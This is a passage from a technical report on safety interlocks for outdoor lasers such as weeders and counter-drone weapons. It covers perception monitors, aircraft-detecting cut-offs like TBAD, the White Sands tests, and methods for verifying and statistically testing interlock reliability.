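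In heavy simulated fog, the input monitor caught 96% of the errors, but only by rejecting nearly every picture. That is acceptable for a laser, which shouldn't fire in heavy fog anyway. With a moderate blur, like the view through frosted glass, it missed 85% of the errors. A thin film of dirt or water on a camera window might blur the view similarly, so there is good reason to fit a separate dirt sensor.

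Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, instead trained a monitor on a detector's mistakes to predict whether the detector had missed anyone in a picture. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set it to reject 5% of the ordinary pictures in which the detector had found everyone. Among the pictures it accepted, the share of people missed fell from 36% to 16%. In rain, snow and fog, the share fell only from 34% to 29%.

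Zimmermann and colleagues also tested standard monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary photographs these did hardly better than guessing, because the detector often missed people in familiar scenes. The learned monitor is more useful, but it has to run a second large network. Checking only some of the pictures, the suggested way to save time, would suit a slow-moving hazard better than a laser that needs a new decision for every pulse.

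These results fit the wider literature. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and found that simple measurements of the input are good at detecting sensor defects, poor light and bad weather, but inadequate for new kinds of objects and familiar objects that look different. They cite an earlier comparison in which most monitors for unfamiliar inputs had many false alarms and many misses when judged against the network's actual errors. They also found little research on what a machine should do after an alarm, but this gap matters less for a laser because it can turn off.

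A monitor that compares two sensors can also miss a failure that affects both. Aslam and colleagues propose one that checks whether a car's camera and lidar report the same nearby objects. If both sensors were blind, they would agree and pass the check, but the proposed architecture also includes a second monitor, which checks whether developers had considered the current situation.

A monitor for unfamiliar scenes should therefore be able to veto a pulse but, like the person-detecting network, never to overrule another sensor. A picture can resemble the network's training data even when someone is in the laser's path. In the pictures that Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor accepted, the detector had missed about one person in six. If the scanner returned "unknown" because of dust and the monitor overruled it because the camera picture looked familiar, the laser could fire at someone the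 camera network had missed.

### A graded response

When visibility is poor, an interlock can keep part of the machine working if it checks how far away its sensors can detect a person. Turning the beam off would be simpler, but a weeder would then stop constantly on a dry afternoon. The table gives one possible scheme, with illustrative numbers, for a weeder whose housing stops all dangerous reflections. "Range" is the distance from the housing at which the checks show that the channel could detect a person.

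| State | Enter when | What may happen | Return to the state above when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Range at least 6 m on every side | All lasers fire at full travel speed | – |
| Shorter range | Range below 6 m on any side | All lasers fire; the driver gets a warning | Range above 7 m for 30 seconds |
| Slower travel, smaller firing area | Range below 3 m at one end of the housing | Half speed; lasers near that end stay off | Range above 4 m for 60 seconds |
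| Beam off | Range below 3 m elsewhere, or any required check fails | No pulses; shutter closed | All checks pass for 60 seconds and a new search finds nobody |
| Lockout | Beam off for 10 minutes, three failures of one check in an hour, or smoke with the beam off | Nothing until a person inspects the machine | Inspection, test and manual reset |

The interlock drops to a lower state immediately, skipping states if necessary, but climbs back one state at a time. The entry and exit values differ because dust comes in gusts. If both limits were 6 metres and the range wavered between 5.9 and 6.1, the machine would keep switching between states. In the lower states, this would let the laser fire during every brief lull in the dust.

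The shorter-range state is safe only if no dangerous light travels beyond the distance at which the interlock can still recognise people. A range of 6 metres is ample for a sealed housing with a 1.3-metre separation distance, but if reflections from glass can escape, the interlock must turn the beam off. An insect-killing laser can't compensate for a shorter range by targeting closer insects, because its beam continues past them.

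In the next state, the interlock shrinks the firing area and enlarges the no-fire zone. Suppose the six-metre weeder's 24 lasers are evenly spaced and dust hides the ground at its left end. Turning off the six lasers nearest that end leaves at least 1.3 metres between the hidden ground and any working laser.

Slowing the machine only slightly reduces how far it moves during the stop time. At 1 metre a second, it moves 20 centimetres in a stop time of 0.2 seconds, so halving its speed saves 10 centimetres. Slowing down helps more by reducing dust and shaking and by letting the machine take more pictures of each patch of ground.

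The limits need to be tested as well as calculated. Kurzidem and colleagues list airborne particles, light level and temperature among the operating conditions that developers should define for a person detector, and recommend adding any other condition that tests show affects the detector. Every extra state adds limits to test, so having only three states (normal, beam off and lockout) may suit a small machine better.

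### Why lower power rarely helps

Reducing the laser's power in poor visibility, instead of shutting it off, protects people only if it brings their exposure below the MPE, and weeding lasers start far above it. Hazard distance falls with the square root of the power, so halving the power of the 100-watt laser at 1,070 nm shortens the hazard distance of the glass reflection from 11 metres to about 8. If the sensors can detect a person only within 3 metres, the power would have to fall to about 7 watts, even before allowing for the person's movement. For a reflection from polished aluminium, it would have to fall to 0.4 watts.

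At lower power, killing the weed still takes about the same energy, so the pulse must be longer. If 100 watts kill it in a tenth of a second, 7 watts take at least 1.4 seconds, and longer if the plant loses heat in the meantime. A person can walk 2.3 metres during the longer pulse, compared with 16 centimetres during the shorter one.

Lower power works for the guide beam used in setup, which can stay below 1 milliwatt. The limit must come from the guide laser's hardware, because a strong laser that software has turned down can return to full power after a fault.

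### Starting again after a blind spell

When the dust settles, the sensors work again, but someone may have arrived undetected in the meantime. In 20 seconds, a person can walk 32 metres, far enough to reach the machine from well outside its range and crouch beside it. Before the laser restarts, the interlock therefore has to search the whole area within reach of the dangerous light, right up to the housing, as it does at any other start.

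Level crossings follow a similar sequence. According to Rail Engineer, the detection system confirms that the crossing is clear, separate equipment confirms that the barriers are closed, and the detection system then checks the crossing again before a train may proceed. The second check finds anyone who entered while the barriers were closing.

After a lockout, somebody has to clean the windows, look for damage and smouldering straw, and reset the machine from outside the danger area. The inspection is also a good test of the channel, with a real person in the current dust and light. If the sensors did not detect anyone while the inspector walked around the machine, the interlock should reject the reset.

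## The record of automatic cut-offs that protect aircraft

Observatories have used automatic detectors to keep their lasers off aircraft since the late 1990s. Several have published how often the detectors closed the shutter and whether they missed any aircraft. The best of these detectors works well largely because most aircraft carry a radio whose signals it can pick up. The US military's counter-drone laser has a similar cut-off, but much less is public about its performance. Makers of laser weeders and insect killers don't appear to have published comparable records.

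### Spotters, cameras and radar

The Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona points six green lasers of 14 to 18 watts each at the sky. Rahmer, Lefebvre and Christou report in *Aircraft safety and operational efficiency during LGS operations* that the hazard distance reaches well into the airspace that airliners use. A direct hit could injure a pilot's eyes, although glare or temporary flash-blindness is more likely.

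For years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required observatories to post people outdoors to watch for aircraft. These spotters closed the laser's shutter when an aircraft came within 25 degrees of the beam, according to *A Radio System for Avoiding Illuminating Aircraft with a Laser Beam* (Coles, Murphy and colleagues, 2009). At the Arizona telescope, four spotters took turns at two stations in shifts of up to an hour. They had to judge from an aircraft's lights in a dark sky how close it would come to the beam.

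The spotters also had to call a laser operator, who then closed the shutter. To make up for the delay, the observatory told them to react at 25 degrees, compared with 12.5 for its automatic detector. The wider zone covers about four times as much sky. In March 2017, the spotters alone triggered one in five closures, and Rahmer and colleagues count these as false positives.

Cameras were an early replacement. *ALFA*, by Davies, Hackenberg and colleagues, describes one at the Calar Alto observatory in Spain that was working by 1998. It pointed along the beam, compared successive half-second exposures and closed the shutter when something moved. Fast clouds and scattered light caused false detections, but only about one every six hours. Its reliability at detecting aircraft was harder to establish because very few flew over the site. Visible and infrared cameras at the Arizona telescope did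 not work as expected, and the observatory switched to a radio system.

The table draws mainly on Murphy's *A Transponder-Based Aircraft Detector for SLR*, which compares the methods. Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that identifies them to air traffic control.

| Method | Why it misses aircraft | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Spotters | Cloud, cold, wandering attention | Misjudged directions; absences |
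| Cameras | Cloud | False stops from birds, bats, insects, satellites, meteors and the Moon |
| Radar | Weak echoes from distant or small aircraft | Interferes with sensitive instruments |
| Transponder receiver | Aircraft without a working transponder | False stops from reflected or overlapping signals |

Radar is less effective at long range because its signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back. Doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker, whereas a transponder's signal, which travels only one way, becomes 4 times weaker.

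Wilson's *Safe laser–beam propagation for interplanetary links* describes three layers of protection that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) combined at a California station that sends laser signals to spacecraft. Two infrared cameras cover the nearest 3.4 kilometres, a radar detects a small aircraft at 26 kilometres and a jumbo jet at 82, and a list of time windows protects satellites. The shutter stays closed unless all three layers are clear, and a light detector confirms whether the beam is on or off.

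These layers mostly cover different distances, so they provide less redundancy than the same number of overlapping layers would. Beyond 3.4 kilometres, the cameras can't back up the radar if it misses an aircraft. Wilson reports that the system ran without incident but doesn't say how many aircraft it detected. At the time, the FAA still required observers outside.

### How two antennas measure an angle

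Coles and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built the *transponder-based aircraft detector* (TBAD), which uses signals aircraft already send. A transponder replies whenever an air traffic radar or another aircraft's collision-avoidance system queries it. TBAD receives these replies and sends no queries of its own.

The strength of a reply doesn't reveal the aircraft's direction. A transponder 60 kilometres away produces a signal 360,000 times weaker than the same transponder at 100 metres, and transmitters range from 70 to 500 watts. TBAD therefore compares two antennas that both point along the laser beam. One is sensitive within a cone about 30 degrees wide and the other within about 90 degrees. If an aircraft transmits with power $P$ from distance $r$, at an angle $\theta$ from the beam, the ratio of the two received powers is

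$$\frac{P_{\text{narrow}}}{P_{\text{broad}}} = \frac{P\,G_{\text{narrow}}(\theta)/r^2}{P\,G_{\text{broad}}(\theta)/r^2} = \frac{G_{\text{narrow}}(\theta)}{G_{\text{broad}}(\theta)},$$

where $G$ is each antenna's sensitivity in that direction. The power and the distance cancel, so the ratio depends only on the angle. In the original design, a ratio above about 3.5 means that the aircraft is within roughly 17 degrees of the beam.

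Any one of four conditions closes the shutter:

- The ratio is above the threshold, and the narrow antenna's signal is strong enough to measure.
- The narrow antenna's signal is so strong that the ratio is no longer reliable.
- The broad antenna's signal is very strong, which means that an aircraft is close, whatever its direction.
- The detector's own supply current is more than 5% away from its normal value.

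The third condition exists because a nearby aircraft can cross into the beam between two transponder replies. It applies within 1.9 kilometres for a 125-watt transponder, the weakest allowed on an airliner. The ratio test has a range of at least 55 kilometres.

TBAD reacts within 30 microseconds of receiving a signal and keeps the shutter closed for five seconds, restarting the count with each new detection. Blocking the beam takes longer than 30 microseconds, because the aircraft's transponder must first send a reply and the shutter must then move. Over remote Mauna Kea in Hawaii, aircraft typically reply about ten times a second. This still leaves plenty of time, since an airliner 10 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, takes about 11 seconds to cross 15 degrees of sky.

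TBAD leaves the shutter open when it receives no signals, so tests of its receiving equipment matter. The supply-current check can reveal a failed amplifier, but probably not a broken cable between the narrow antenna and its amplifier. If that cable broke, the ratio would stay low, every aircraft would seem to be off to the side, and only very near ones would still trigger the shutter. The inventors also supply a transmitter that imitates an aircraft. An observatory can connect it by cable or, to test the antennas too, let it transmit through the air.

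### False stops in San Diego

The observatory sites had so little air traffic that the inventors also tested TBAD on their campus, with the antennas pointing 25 degrees above the horizon towards San Diego's airport, 17 kilometres away. The detector signalled for the shutter to be closed 40% of the time, and 80% during the busiest hours. Many of these stops were false, because signals reflected off other objects and overlapping replies from several aircraft distorted the ratio.

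| Processing | Closed, pointing towards the airport | Closed, pointing straight up |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio measured over the whole pulse | 40% | 3% |
| Ratio measured only in the first 50 nanoseconds | 7% | 0.4% |
| Same, with more than 10 detections in 5 seconds required | 3% | 0.1% |

The first change worked because a reflected signal travels further and arrives later. Radio waves cover 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds, so a reflection whose path is more than 15 metres longer than the direct signal's arrives too late to be measured. Coles and colleagues found that this sharply reduced false stops without making the system worse at detecting aircraft near the beam. Even drastic filtering never brought the closed time below 2%, which was probably the share of time aircraft spent in the protected zone.

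Requiring more than 10 detections is riskier because it delays the cut-off. At a typical rate of 12 detections a second, the delay is about 0.9 seconds, and an aircraft that replied only twice a second would never reach the required number. An airliner 10 kilometres away moves little more than 1 degree in 0.9 seconds, so the delay is acceptable for a telescope. It is too long for a laser weeder, because a person walks 1.4 metres in that time.

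### The record at Apache Point

The inventors first installed TBAD at Apache Point Observatory in New Mexico, which fires a laser at reflectors on the Moon. Over the first 72 full nights, TBAD closed the laser's shutter for a median of 70 seconds a night, and a real aircraft triggered every closure.

A later campaign compared TBAD with Flight Explorer, a commercial flight-tracking service. In 783 hours of operation over about three months, TBAD detected roughly 900 flights and triggered 108 closures, which kept the shutter closed for 3,453 seconds, or 0.12% of the time. Flight Explorer clearly showed about 70 flights crossing the protected zone, and TBAD reacted to all of them, although that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 4%. The other closures seem to have come from military or low-flying aircraft that Flight Explorer didn't track.

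Murphy, who reports these figures, helped invent TBAD and belongs to the company formed to sell it. Other observatories have reported similar results. The Keck Observatory on Mauna Kea tested the detector by hiring aircraft to fly planned routes past its telescopes, and the detector passed. In Arizona, Rahmer and colleagues compared TBAD with Flight Explorer, a public tracking website and the spotters' notes, and found that it had detected every aircraft that entered its zone.

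Flight logs, though, are a poor test of TBAD's main limitation, which is that it can't detect aircraft without transponders. Tracking services also depend heavily on transponders, so such an aircraft would probably be missing from both records. Sightings by eye are more independent. In San Diego, people saw roughly 100 aircraft, including helicopters and small private planes, and TBAD picked up a signal from every one.

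In the United States, most aircraft below 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) don't have to use a transponder. Murphy says crop dusters and vintage planes are the most likely to fly without one. This matters less at an observatory 2,800 metres up a mountain than it would on a farm, where crop dusters fly.

### Where observatories use it now

By early 2015, the FAA had allowed three telescopes, one at Apache Point and two at Keck, to rely on TBAD alone. *US Adaptive Optics Roadmap to Achieve Astro2020* (Christou, Chun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FAA has since removed the requirement for human spotters at observatories that make artificial stars with lasers.

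*Laser Safety at NASA's New Laser Ranging Stations* (Hoffman, McGarry and colleagues, 2022) lists the methods used to protect aircraft across NASA's network of stations, which measure distances to satellites. Several stations use radar because it also detects aircraft that send no signal, and two still relied on human observers. A planned station at Ny-Ålesund, in the Norwegian Arctic, can't use radar because the law there requires radio silence, so it will detect aircraft by receiving the positions they broadcast.

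Even with automatic cut-offs, observatories still lose laser time to aircraft. Flights are so frequent near the Arizona telescope and Lick Observatory in California that both tend not to schedule laser work in the first half of the night. Christou and colleagues suggest that busy sites consider ultraviolet lasers at 355 nanometres (nm), which expose an aircraft to less than 1% of the maximum permissible exposure (MPE). These lasers don't need an aircraft detector to protect eyes, but they correct the telescope's images less well.

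### The counter-drone laser's checks

A counter-drone laser is meant to hit targets in the air, so it can't shut off for every flying object. The Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, built around AeroVironment's LOCUST system, has to distinguish protected aircraft from targets.

AeroVironment says that any one of the laser's internal checks can prevent it from firing. The command system that directs the laser can also block it. That system combines radar, transponder signals and other data into one picture of the surrounding airspace. If protected aircraft or restricted airspace are nearby, the laser won't fire, even if the operator points it there and presses the button.

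AeroVironment adds that its team has held more than 66 test events in four years and engaged over a thousand drones without incident. The company doesn't say how often an aircraft came near the beam or whether the laser stopped when one did, which is the information needed to judge the interlock's reliability.

The company also points out that the beam is focused on the target and spreads out beyond it, and is about ten times weaker within a few hundred metres. This reduces the risk of damage to a distant aircraft, but eyes are far more sensitive than metal. If the wavelength is close to 1,070 nm, a 20-kilowatt beam must be about 13 metres wide before a tenth of a second's exposure is within the MPE, and about 23 metres wide for exposures of 10 seconds or more.

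### The White Sands tests

The military and the FAA tested the laser on 7 and 8 March 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. During one test, the laser was tracking a simulated target, without firing, when it shut down. The testers didn't know why at first, but then found that an aircraft on its way to Albuquerque, far beyond the laser's reach, had come within one degree of the line of aim.

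Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop that this was a "tipping point" in showing the FAA that the cut-off worked. The event is useful evidence because nobody had arranged it, but it happened only once and was, strictly speaking, a false stop, since the aircraft was in no danger. The testers' confusion suggests that the machine should display the reason for each stop, so operators can tell a correct stop from a fault.

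On the second day, officials flew several aircraft behind simulated targets. The laser shut down when it received their *ADS-B* signals, which broadcast an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and velocity. McLellan said the tests included friendly, threatening and unknown aircraft at various distances, and the system prevented firing in multiple scenarios.

Neither ADS-B nor TBAD can detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, but they find an aircraft's direction in different ways. TBAD measures the direction of the radio signal, while a system that uses ADS-B calculates the direction from the aircraft's reported position and the laser's own position and heading. An error in any of these shifts the result, and so does delay. An airliner crossing 10 kilometres away moves about 1.4 degrees in a second, so a one-second-old position could put it on the wrong side of a one-degree boundary.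 The software can correct for this by using the reported velocity, but a wider zone allows for larger errors.

AeroVironment says the command system includes radar, which could detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The published account of the tests doesn't show whether radar alone ever stopped the laser.

The testers also fired at the grounded fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds, at the laser's maximum effective range. A task force spokesperson said the beam caused no structural damage. That result doesn't show how the beam would affect a pilot's eyes through a cockpit window.

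The Pentagon didn't release the test results, so outsiders can't count the trials or find out whether the cut-off ever failed. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that a safety assessment it had completed with the Pentagon found that counter-drone lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The two agencies' safety agreement remains private. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the task force declined to provide a copy but said the agreement's framework would apply to any counter-drone system used in the country.

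The military has since used these lasers more widely. After the shootdowns at the Mexican border in August, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026) reported plans to protect the Florida launch site. In November a LOCUST laser was guarding President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate (Trevithick, 2026, *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate*). The estate is only a few kilometres from an international airport, so the cut-off there may have to act much more often than at a remote test range. A public count of how often it stops the laser would be better evidence than another demonstration.

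### Balloons and a border agency's drone

The tests took place because of two incidents in Texas the month before. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon near Fort Bliss, next to El Paso's airport, without coordinating with the FAA. The FAA announced on 11 February that it was closing the airspace over the city for ten days, but reopened it within hours. By then, airlines had cancelled 14 flights and some medical flights had changed route, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

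Accounts differ on what the laser hit, if anything. The transportation secretary blamed drones from a Mexican cartel. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an unnamed official told NPR the object appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser didn't hit a target. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees aviation, called the details "unclear", according to Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*.

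The second incident is better established. On 26 February, troops near Fort Hancock shot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. The agency hadn't told the military about the flight. A joint government statement called the drone "seemingly threatening".

Both shots could have happened with all of AeroVironment's published checks working. A balloon sends no signal that would mark it as harmless. The command system could have protected the agency's drone only if someone had entered it as friendly, and the agency hadn't reported the flight. A person pressed the fire button both times, so human control didn't prevent the mistakes either.

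An interlock that protects known aircraft doesn't correct a wrong identification of the target. Correcting that error requires a separate check, such as a shared register of friendly flights or a second person who confirms what the object is. A register fails whenever an operator forgets to use it.

A single fault can make both kinds of error more likely, as with the weeder and the worker in muddy boots. If an aircraft's transponder fails, the cut-off has no signal to react to, and the people choosing targets may find the aircraft more suspicious because it isn't transmitting. Cameras should help an operator recognise a crewed aircraft, but the balloon reports suggest that recognition can fail.

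The senators who examined the incidents focused on coordination. Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) that agency leaders had acknowledged "serious interagency failures". Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) asked three inspectors general for a joint investigation. She wrote that, according to the FAA, the Pentagon hadn't supplied the data for a safety assessment before the El Paso incident. But a Pentagon nominee told senators that coordination had lasted 14 months and that the law didn't require the FAA's approval. No findings from such an investigation appear to be public.

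### People carry no transponder

TBAD's accuracy at detecting aircraft doesn't carry over to detecting people near a laser weeder, because people walk through fields without transmitters. Radio tags protect only the people who wear them. Aviation law, by contrast, requires aircraft to carry a transponder in much of the airspace, and pilots have their own reasons to keep it working.

If workers did wear tags, two antennas on the weeder could compare their signals in the same way, and a weak tag battery wouldn't change the measured angle. But the angle wouldn't be enough, because the no-fire zone has to cover a wider angle when a person is closer. The weeder would also need a rule like TBAD's third condition, which stops the laser for any very strong signal, whatever its direction. The machine's metal parts would reflect the signals, and a worker's body could block them.

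A weeder also has far less time to react. An airliner 10 kilometres away takes about 11 seconds to cross 15 degrees, but someone walking past 2 metres from the laser crosses the same angle in a third of a second. Five-second holds do little to disrupt a telescope's work because aircraft are rare. On the commercial weeder, each hold would cancel more than 600 pulses if every laser had to stop.

The San Diego tests are easier to apply to a weeder because their lesson about reducing false stops holds for any kind of sensor. Designers should improve the measurement first, and make the detector wait for repeated detections only if people can't reach the beam during the wait.

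NASA's laser-ranging stations use different equipment to protect aircraft and people on the ground. For people, the design has switches on the entrances, pressure pads and fail-safe blocks that stop the beam, none of which has to recognise a person. Hoffman and colleagues also require the safety system to be completely separate from the software that runs the station. That software may read the safety system's status and enable the removal of a block, but it can't make any other safety decision.

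A field has no entrances to fit with switches, but a pressure-sensitive strip along the edge of a weeder's housing could stop the laser when the strip touches a leg or a hand. Because the strip would detect people only on contact, it could only back up longer-range sensors.

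## Testing and proving the interlock

When observatories asked to rely on an automatic cut-off, they had years of logs to show. A new laser weeder has no such logs, so its designers have to break "the interlock is safe" into claims small enough to check. The National Academies recommend this for software in general. They also recommend separating crucial claims from desirable ones and prominently stating assumptions about the surroundings.

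| Claim | Example for a weeder | Method |
|---|---|---|
| No pulse without a live permit | Last clear check at most 4 ms old | Model checking |
| No pulse into a no-fire zone | Pointing error within half a degree | Model checking, then a guide beam swept across the zone's edge |
| Beam off within the stop time | 0.2 seconds | Photodiode |
| Every listed single fault ends in beam off | 40 faults | Fault injection |
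| The human-detection channel finds people at a stated rate in stated conditions | Misses under 1 in 1,000, in daylight and light dust | Staged trials |
| Joint misses stay below a stated rate | Under 1 in 100,000 | Staged trials that record both channels, plus evidence of independence |

### Searching every state of the permit logic

A test tries some of the sequences of events that a machine could go through. A *model checker*, a program that explores a simplified description of the machine, tries all of them. In the notation such programs use, the claim about permits becomes

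$$\text{AG}\,(\text{beam on} \rightarrow a \le 2).$$

Here $a$ counts the 2-millisecond steps since the interlock last found the path clear. A means "in every possible sequence of events" and G means "at every moment".

Suppose a designer sends permits to the laser driver over a data link, which can hold a message back when it is busy. The driver starts a 4-millisecond timer when a permit arrives and keeps the beam on until the timer runs out. The model needs only three variables: $a$ (0, 1, 2, or 3 and more), the link (empty or holding a permit) and the timer (0, 1 or 2 steps left). That makes at most 24 states. The checker starts with the beam off, follows every possible next step and finds this sequence:

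| Time | Path | $a$ | Data link | Timer | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Clear | 0 | Holds a new permit | 0 | Off |
| 2 ms | Person | 1 | Still holds it | 0 | Off |
| 4 ms | Person | 2 | Still holds it | 0 | Off |
| 6 ms | Person | 3 | Delivers it | 2 | On |

The timer measures the permit's age from when it arrives instead of when it was issued. A serial number wouldn't catch the mistake, because the driver has never received this permit before. Ordinary testing would probably miss it too, since the link has to stall in the same few milliseconds that somebody steps into the path. If each permit carries its time of issue and the driver subtracts the time the permit spent waiting, the checker finds no sequence that breaks the rule.

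A real interlock has more variables, but 20 yes-or-no variables still give only about a million states, which a computer can search quickly. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles that number. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it, which favours an interlock with few parts.

The proof depends on the model's assumption that the path is clear whenever the sensor reports "clear". A model checker can't confirm this for a trained network because the network has no complete specification. Existing proof methods also don't scale to large networks, as the National Academies point out. The designer should therefore model a detector that can report anything at any time, prove that the interlock responds correctly to whatever it reports, and measure the real detector's performance separately.

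### Timing the cut-off

The stop time begins when a person becomes detectable, so the test has to record that moment as well as the end of the beam. The tester can fire the laser into a beam dump while a dummy slides into the sensor's view. The dummy breaks a light barrier at the edge of the view, which starts a clock. A photodiode, which turns light into an electric current within microseconds, detects stray laser light and shows when the last pulse ends. Silicon photodiodes work at 940 nm, but 2,000 nm requires a photodiode made of another material. The targeting computer should request pulses back to back, so that an ordinary gap between them doesn't look like a stop.

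The dummy also has to arrive at random moments in the sensor's cycle. Suppose a camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, the software must detect a person in two pictures, and processing takes 60 milliseconds. The beam stops about 93 milliseconds after the dummy appears if it appears just before a picture, and about 126 milliseconds after if it appears just after one. A test rig synchronised with the camera could measure 93 milliseconds every time.

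Even with random arrivals, 300 trials have a 5% chance of including none of the slowest 1% of stops. Designers should therefore calculate the worst-case stopping time from the delays of the individual parts, then check it against measurements taken while the processor is hot and busy. They also need to time each cut-off alone, once with the shutter held open and once with the driver held on, because otherwise the faster one hides a failure of the slower.

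### Breaking things on purpose

In a fault test, engineers damage one signal at a time and watch the beam.

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Unplug the cable | No permit |
| Freeze | Repeat an old picture of empty ground | "Unknown" when the frame counter stops |
| Delay | Hold the signal back for half a second | The interlock rejects the old time stamp |
| Contradict | Report the shutter open after a command to close it | Beam off and lockout |

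Ten signals have 40 such faults, which makes 120 tests if engineers try each fault with the laser idle, then aiming, then firing. Testing pairs of faults on different signals adds 2,160 more. The paired tests are worth automating because a first fault can go unnoticed until a second one happens.

The tester also needs a record of why the beam stopped. If the camera is frozen but the scanner stops the laser because it detects the tester's boot, the tester still doesn't know whether the camera check works.

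These tests can expose faults such as a broken antenna cable, which TBAD's supply-current check would probably miss. Coles and colleagues report that TBAD also sends a message once a minute to confirm that it is working. That interval suits a telescope but not a weeder, which fires 8,000 pulses in a minute.

### Staged trials

When dangerous encounters are rare, testers have to stage them. Darker View's *Testing TBAD with UAVSAR*, an account by a Keck engineer, reports that in most of its first year on one of the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, TBAD logged only one aircraft that would have triggered the shutter. The team then learned of a NASA survey plane that crossed the island more than a dozen times a day, staying within a tube ten metres wide. For three days they pointed the telescope at places where the plane was due to pass.

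SAE International's *Criteria for Laser Control Measures for Aviation Safety* (AS6029B, 2023) is an aviation standard for judging such protection. It covers outdoor lasers that could expose people in aircraft to more than the MPE or disturb them with visible light. It applies to control measures ranging from human observers to automatic systems, and SAE revised it because these measures are becoming more automated. Operators can use it to seek a "Letter of Non-Objection" from the FAA. It excludes systems that deliberately aim at aircraft, so it probably doesn't cover counter-drone lasers.

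The first edition of SAE International's *Performance Criteria for Laser Control Measures Used for Aviation Safety* includes a worked example that gives the apparent speed of aircraft and checks whether the system's field of view and reaction time are adequate. According to Murphy, flights chartered by Keck later showed that TBAD complied with the second edition. Designers of a laser weeder could use the same reasoning for people on foot, with ground trials instead of flights.

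The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), a British project, has published a sequence of three tests for farm robots. The detector must first pass a test on recordings, so that people aren't put near a machine that can't yet detect them. In the second test, described in ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), the robot stands still while people and dummies appear in front of it, and an observer notes whether it signals a detection. The people wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, sometimes carry a tray or a box, and may be partly hidden. In the third test, described in ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), the robot travels down a path 10 to 20 metres long towards a dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box.

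The sequence is sensible, but the conditions are mild. The ground is firm and dry, and the light is between 100 and 1,000 lux, while full sun is around 100,000. The standing dummies are 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, so a robot could pass without being tested on a dummy that is child-sized or lying down. The third test also allows the robot half a second to react after it detects something, and a person walks 80 centimetres in that time. The test doesn't count the time the robot takes to detect something.

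Trials of a laser need a wider range of conditions. Five postures (including a crawling, child-sized dummy), four kinds of clothing, three degrees of cover and four kinds of weather give 240 combinations. The dummies also have to resemble people to every sensor. An unheated dummy is nearly invisible to a thermal camera, and a hollow plastic one may barely reflect radar. Volunteers can replace the dummies in most scenes when the laser is disabled.

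Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021), in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, built an outdoor test stand with moving parts for person-detecting sensors on farm robots. Such machinery can repeat an approach more exactly than a volunteer can, and it can keep running in the rain. But Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2024), in *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems*, note that the seasons limit farm experiments, so developers have to plan them specially. A team that misses the few weeks when a crop is knee-high may have to wait a year to test at that height.

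Testers also have to vary the background. The National Academies describe a network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the picture as evidence of a bear. If every volunteer approaches along the same gravel track, the detector may have learned to respond to the track. Testers can check for this by putting the same people in front of different backgrounds.

### What a run without misses proves

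If a channel misses a fraction $p$ of people, the chance that it finds everyone in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For very small $n$ the approximation is poor, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
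|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

TBAD's perfect score on about 70 aircraft crossings supports only the claim that it misses fewer than about 4% of crossings. ARRNet requires detection in at least 95% of trials but only five repeats of each trial. A detector that misses one person in three would pass all five repeats about 13% of the time.

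Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if there are no misses and about 4,700 if there is one. Testers should not dismiss a miss as a fluke and keep counting towards 3,000.

The result also depends on the mix of people in the trials. Suppose a channel misses 2% of crouching people and 0.05% of walking people. If a tenth of the people near the machine are crouching, it misses about 0.25% overall. On a farm where workers weed by hand and half of them crouch, it misses about 1%. Stating a rate for each condition is safer than stating a single average, but testing all 240 combinations to the 1% level would take 72,000 trials, or 1,200 hours at one a minute. Testers would have to concentrate on the combinations they expect to be hardest.

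### Why very low rates are out of reach

Whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often people come near the beam. Suppose someone comes within reach of it once every ten hours of work, and the target is fewer than one missed person in 100,000 hours. The channel may then miss at most 1 person in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 trials, or 500 hours at one trial a minute, which is laborious but possible. A target of one in 10 million hours would take 3 million trials, or 25 working years.

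At NASA, Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. If ten thousand copies ran at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

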